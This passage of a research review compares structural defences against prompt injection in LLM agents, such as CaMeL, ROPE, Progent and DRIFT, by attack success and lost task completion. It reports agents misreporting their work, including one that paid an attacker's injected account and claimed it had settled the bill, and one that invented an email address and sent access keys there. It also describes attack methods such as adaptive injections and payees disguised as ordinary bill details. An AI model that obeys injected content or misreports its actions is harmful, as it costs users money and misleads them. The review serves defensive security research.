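Better evidence about the document itself would help more. Ma and colleagues suggest that verified signatures could make more sources eligible for their checks. If the plumber digitally signed the invoice and the user had named the plumber as a source, the software could accept the account number in the original and reject one in an altered copy.

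## How well do structural defences hold, and what do they cost?

A defence proven to keep unapproved account numbers from reaching a payment tool may still block genuine bills, and it may work less well outside the conditions of the proof. Researchers have begun to test for both problems, using attacks that adapt to each defence and tasks closer to the ones people give their agents.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

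*AutoDojo* points out that the study of twelve defences by Nasr and colleagues covered prompts, filters and trained models, but no structural defences. *AutoDojo* tests ten defences, four of them structural, on five agent models in AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel workplaces. The attacker doesn't know which defence is running and never sees the agent's reasoning. A language model writes a text to plant, is told only how many of several user requests led to the attacker's goal, and revises the text.

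The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, the model that attacks succeeded against most often. The attack figures are shares of 389 test cases. The last column shows the share of 57 user tasks that the agent completed without an attack.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder (a warning before each tool result) | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
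| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Progent (structural) | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT (structural) | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE (structural) | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL (structural) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

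PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. The attack success rate against DataFilter, a model that removes suspected instructions from tool results, rose from 12.6% with fixed attacks to 33.4% with adaptive ones. CaMeL and ROPE, which track where data came from, held up much better, as did Progent. DRIFT, which plans the expected tool calls from the user's request and has a language model judge any departure, did worse under adaptive attack but still stopped most attempts.

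In five rows the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, because the test required the program to write a new text rather than reuse an old one. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, so the higher figure in each row is the safer guide.

These attacks were too weak to show much about defences on a robust model. Even with no defence, they succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 1.8% of cases, which leaves little for a defence to improve. Four of *AutoDojo*'s six authors also helped design ROPE, so independent tests are valuable.

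*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, from the security company LaunchSafe, reports one such test. The researchers ran Progent with a small open-weight model, and it cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack aimed at the model that writes Progent's policies, and the rate was 2.6%. They caution that the new wording may have been less persuasive to the agent, so the low rate could reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

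An attacker can also spread a goal over several emails, calendar entries and files, so that no single text looks hostile. When Ma and colleagues tried a published set of such attacks, the attacks succeeded in 71% of cases against undefended GPT-4o-mini, 10.7% with DRIFT, 8.7% with Progent and none with ROPE. Spreading the attack out changes what the agent reads and when, but the attacker's account number still comes from a source that ROPE does not accept.

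CaMeL's threat model treats tools as trustworthy, and it did less well when this assumption was broken. *APEX* tested it on part of a benchmark called ASB, in which some of the agent's tools belong to the attacker. An adaptive attack raised the attack success rate against CaMeL from 10.75% to 26.25%, while the rate against *APEX*'s own defence stayed at zero. The broken assumption may explain much of the difference.

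### When the user leaves the decision to a document

How much a filter helps depends heavily on the user's task. *AutoDojo* sorts tasks by how much they let outside content decide what the agent does. The next table gives the success rates of its adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini for each kind of task.

| What the request settles | Example | No defence | DataFilter | PIGuard | ProtectAI | Progent | ROPE |
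|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The action and its details | Change my address to the one given here | 32.3% | 20.5% | 17.3% | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| The action only | Pay the bill in this file | 60.5% | 38.2% | 31.1% | 18.5% | 10.1% | 4.6% |
| Neither | Do everything on the to-do list at this web address | 79.2% | 54.2% | 54.2% | 45.8% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The bottom row covers only four tasks, and its 54.2% represents 13 of 24 cases. AgentDyn, the benchmark with helpful third-party instructions, has 114 cases of this kind and gave a similar result. Without a defence, 82% of adaptive attacks succeeded when the request left the action open, compared with 26% when it settled everything. The pattern did not appear in the everyday errands setting, one of AgentDyn's three.

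Delegation makes filtering harder because it turns outside text into part of the request. A filter looks for instructions to the agent. If the user has already said "pay the bill in this file", the attacker can insert a false payee without writing an instruction. In one of *AutoDojo*'s cases, PIGuard removed a fixed injection from a bill but passed the adaptive version unchanged because it looked like ordinary payment details. The agent paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill.

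Filtering a to-do list is even harder, because every item is an instruction and the user has asked the agent to follow them all. An attacker's item may use exactly the words the user would have used, so even a better filter could not tell the two apart from the text alone.

Structural defences did better on these tasks partly because they prevented the agent from doing them. When a request was open-ended, Progent and DRIFT often limited the agent to reading, which blocked the attacker's payment but would have blocked a genuine one too. Progent still let the attack through in 5 of the 24 cases when the agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

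### The cost in completed tasks

On Claude Haiku 4.5, DRIFT cut the number of completed tasks from 40 (70.2%) to 26 (45.6%), while only one fewer attack out of 389 succeeded. The trade-off would probably look better against a stronger attacker, but these results show that a structural defence can block many legitimate tasks and add little security when the model already resists most attacks.

CaMeL lost more than any other defence on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE each lost at most about 7 points on the three models in *AutoDojo*'s main results, but more than 10 points at least once on the other two.

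Other tests of CaMeL give much better figures. Its designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *APEX* reports 76.3% against 88.7% with no attack, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while *AutoDojo* measured only 38.6% for CaMeL on the same model. *AutoDojo* left out AgentDojo's 40 Workspace tasks, which can explain at most part of the gap. Even if CaMeL completed all 40 in the *APEX* test, it must also have completed at least 34 of the other 57, or 60%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from how each team set up the agent and its policies. A developer therefore can't predict from one published figure how much CaMeL will reduce task completion.

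AgentDojo also makes defences that plan ahead look better than they are. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) counted only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require an agent to change its plan after reading something. All 60 of AgentDyn's tasks require this, and they take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. In a typical case, a checkout page tells the agent to log in first.

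With GPT-4o, the undefended agent completed 53% of these tasks, DRIFT 30% and Progent 7%. CaMeL completed none with GPT-4o or any of the other three models in the main comparison, because it writes its whole program before seeing the page. Progent had trouble choosing permissions from a larger set of tools, and its errors accumulated until it blocked almost everything useful. CaMeL's attack success rate was also zero, but an agent that does nothing would have the same rate.

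Li and colleagues concluded that existing defences are far from ready for real use and suggested that training models to resist attacks might be more practical. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained in this way, completed 55% of the tasks, and 9% of the attacks against it succeeded. Those attacks were fixed, though, and the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues had succeeded against the same model almost every time. The recommendation to use training is therefore less well supported than the finding that defences cause agents to complete fewer tasks.

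Structural defences vary just as widely in how much computation they add. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls in LaunchSafe's test, and CaMeL uses nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* reviewed 41 defences of all kinds and found that 33 add computation.

### Attempts to reduce the losses

Some designers reply that these comparisons are unfair. Many real agents stop and ask a person before any important action, but a benchmark usually credits the undefended agent with every task it finishes, as though it never had to ask. The defended agent gets no credit if the software blocks a step that a person could have approved. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, by researchers at Microsoft and two universities, proposes a different measure:

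TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k human approvals each / all tasks

TCR stands for task completion rate. At k = 0 the agent works alone, and with unlimited approvals the measure is the usual benchmark score. The objection applies to AgentDyn, where Li and colleagues told agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation.

Prudentia is a version of FIDES in which the planning model is given the security rules, so it can take them into account when planning. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document rather than approve each action. If a trusted colleague's email lists ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without approvals than FIDES did, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals.

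Those counts come from runs with no attack, and they assume that the user approves every necessary step. A wrong answer can do more harm when the user is vouching for a document. If an attacker has added an eleventh job to the email and the user vouches for the email without noticing, the agent may treat that job as trusted too.

ROPE, which leaves the agent free to choose its steps, reduces task completion less. Ma and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of AgentDyn tasks with ROPE, compared with 46.7% with no defence, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. Fixed attacks succeeded against ROPE in 0.3% of cases. *AutoDojo* reports a somewhat higher completion rate for ROPE, 43.3%, from its own run.

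Ma and colleagues also looked into why tasks failed when there was no attack. With ROPE in place, 215 of 411 runs failed across both benchmarks and all their models, but ROPE had blocked something in only 96 of those. In 83 of the 96, the correct value appeared only in content that an outsider could have written, like the account number on the electricity bill. ROPE therefore interferes with legitimate tasks mostly when the user leaves the agent to find a detail in such content, and those details are also what the attacker wants to change.

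Other systems try to reduce unnecessary blocking. *APPA* (2026), whose corresponding author works at Archestra, helps an agent recover after the software blocks an action, where simpler systems abandon the task. It completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks in its tests, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. *Sightline* (2026) deals with labels that spread too far. Under the cautious rule that FIDES uses, one untrusted email can cause an unrelated answer to be labelled untrusted. *Sightline* estimates which inputs the output drew on and keeps only their labels. None of 34 attack calls got through a policy that used these labels. But the estimate can be wrong. *Sightline* kept the right labels for almost all attacks, so a developer who uses it gives up some certainty in exchange for fewer false alarms.

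Structural defences are particularly hard to apply to agents that work through screenshots, because the planning model would have to write its program without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare branches for many possible situations, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The average program had about 40 branches, compared with 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

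Text on the screen could not add an action to the program, but a misleading picture could still send the program down the wrong existing branch, for example to a hostile website. Foerster and colleagues left out rules on arguments because a click at a given point has no fixed meaning for a rule to refer to. They instead tested cross-checks by other software and models, and found ways around them.

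### What structural defences leave uncovered

Fixed attacks got past ROPE 51 times in all of Ma and colleagues' tests. The table shows where the harm occurred.

| Location of the harm | Cases | What happened |
|---|---:|---|
| The agent's reply to the user | 23 | The reply included a hotel that the attacker wanted to promote |
| Content sent to a permitted recipient | 21 | In one case, a message to a colleague the user had named contained a phishing link |
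| A value the user had left to outside content | 7 | The genuine value and the false one came from the same source |

These cases don't contradict the proof for ROPE, because the proof doesn't cover the harmful text or value in any of them. Ma and colleagues say that a defence cannot handle the hotel case if it checks only tool calls. CaMeL's designers likewise exclude misleading summaries from their aims. This scope is clearly stated, but it leaves out a large part of what assistants do.

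Ma and colleagues suggest that platforms could counter the phishing link by certifying the content of messages as well as the sender. For delegated values, they say users should make more detailed requests. Software could try to guess which value the user would have wanted, but it would need a language model to do so, and an attacker could try to mislead that model. More detailed requests would help, but users would have to do some of the work they hoped to delegate.

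Defences also fail when their policies allow too much. ROPE normally used Claude Opus 4.8 to choose its rules. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, the attack success rate on AgentDyn rose from 0.3% to 5.8%. Forbidding the model to loosen any default rule cut the rate to zero, both for Gemini 3 Flash and for the two other cheap models they tried, but the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of its tasks, about half as many as with Opus. Missing labels are also dangerous because, according to LaunchSafe's researchers, FIDES treats data that a developer forgets to label as trusted.

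A defence is easier to attack when it relies on a model's judgement after untrusted text has come in. DRIFT does this whenever the agent departs from the plan. In Ma and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-235B, adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5%. ROPE avoids the problem because its router never reads untrusted text. *APEX* falls in between, since a model may have to choose among several permitted values, and the proof assumes that it chooses correctly. For requests that a fixed contract can't fully cover, such as carrying out the tasks in an email, *APEX* proposes limiting who may give instructions and what they may authorise, and asking the user before changing those limits.

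Private data can also leak through an agent's actions, such as a payment that reveals something about a bank balance. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two leaks of this general kind in CaMeL itself.

Hiding text from the planning model can create a new problem even when no attacker is involved. Ma and colleagues describe a test of a defence called Prompt Flow Integrity, in which a user asked an agent to email access keys to a contact whose address was in the inbox. The defence had masked the address, so the agent made one up and sent the keys there.

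### Use in products

Products already include simpler structural limits. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot all rely on a person to confirm certain consequential actions. The paper argues that these agents lack the information about data needed to recognise when confirmation is unnecessary, and that their rules of thumb may also fail to request it when they should. ChatGPT's Safe Url check, which looks for conversation data being sent to a third party, is closer to information-flow control but covers only one kind of risk.

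Supplying the right policies and labels is harder than attaching a stricter check to an existing agent. Progent, for example, can run as a proxy between an agent and its tools without any change to the agent. A company whose agent pays known suppliers already has most of the information it needs in its own records, whereas the maker of a general assistant depends on many services that other companies run.
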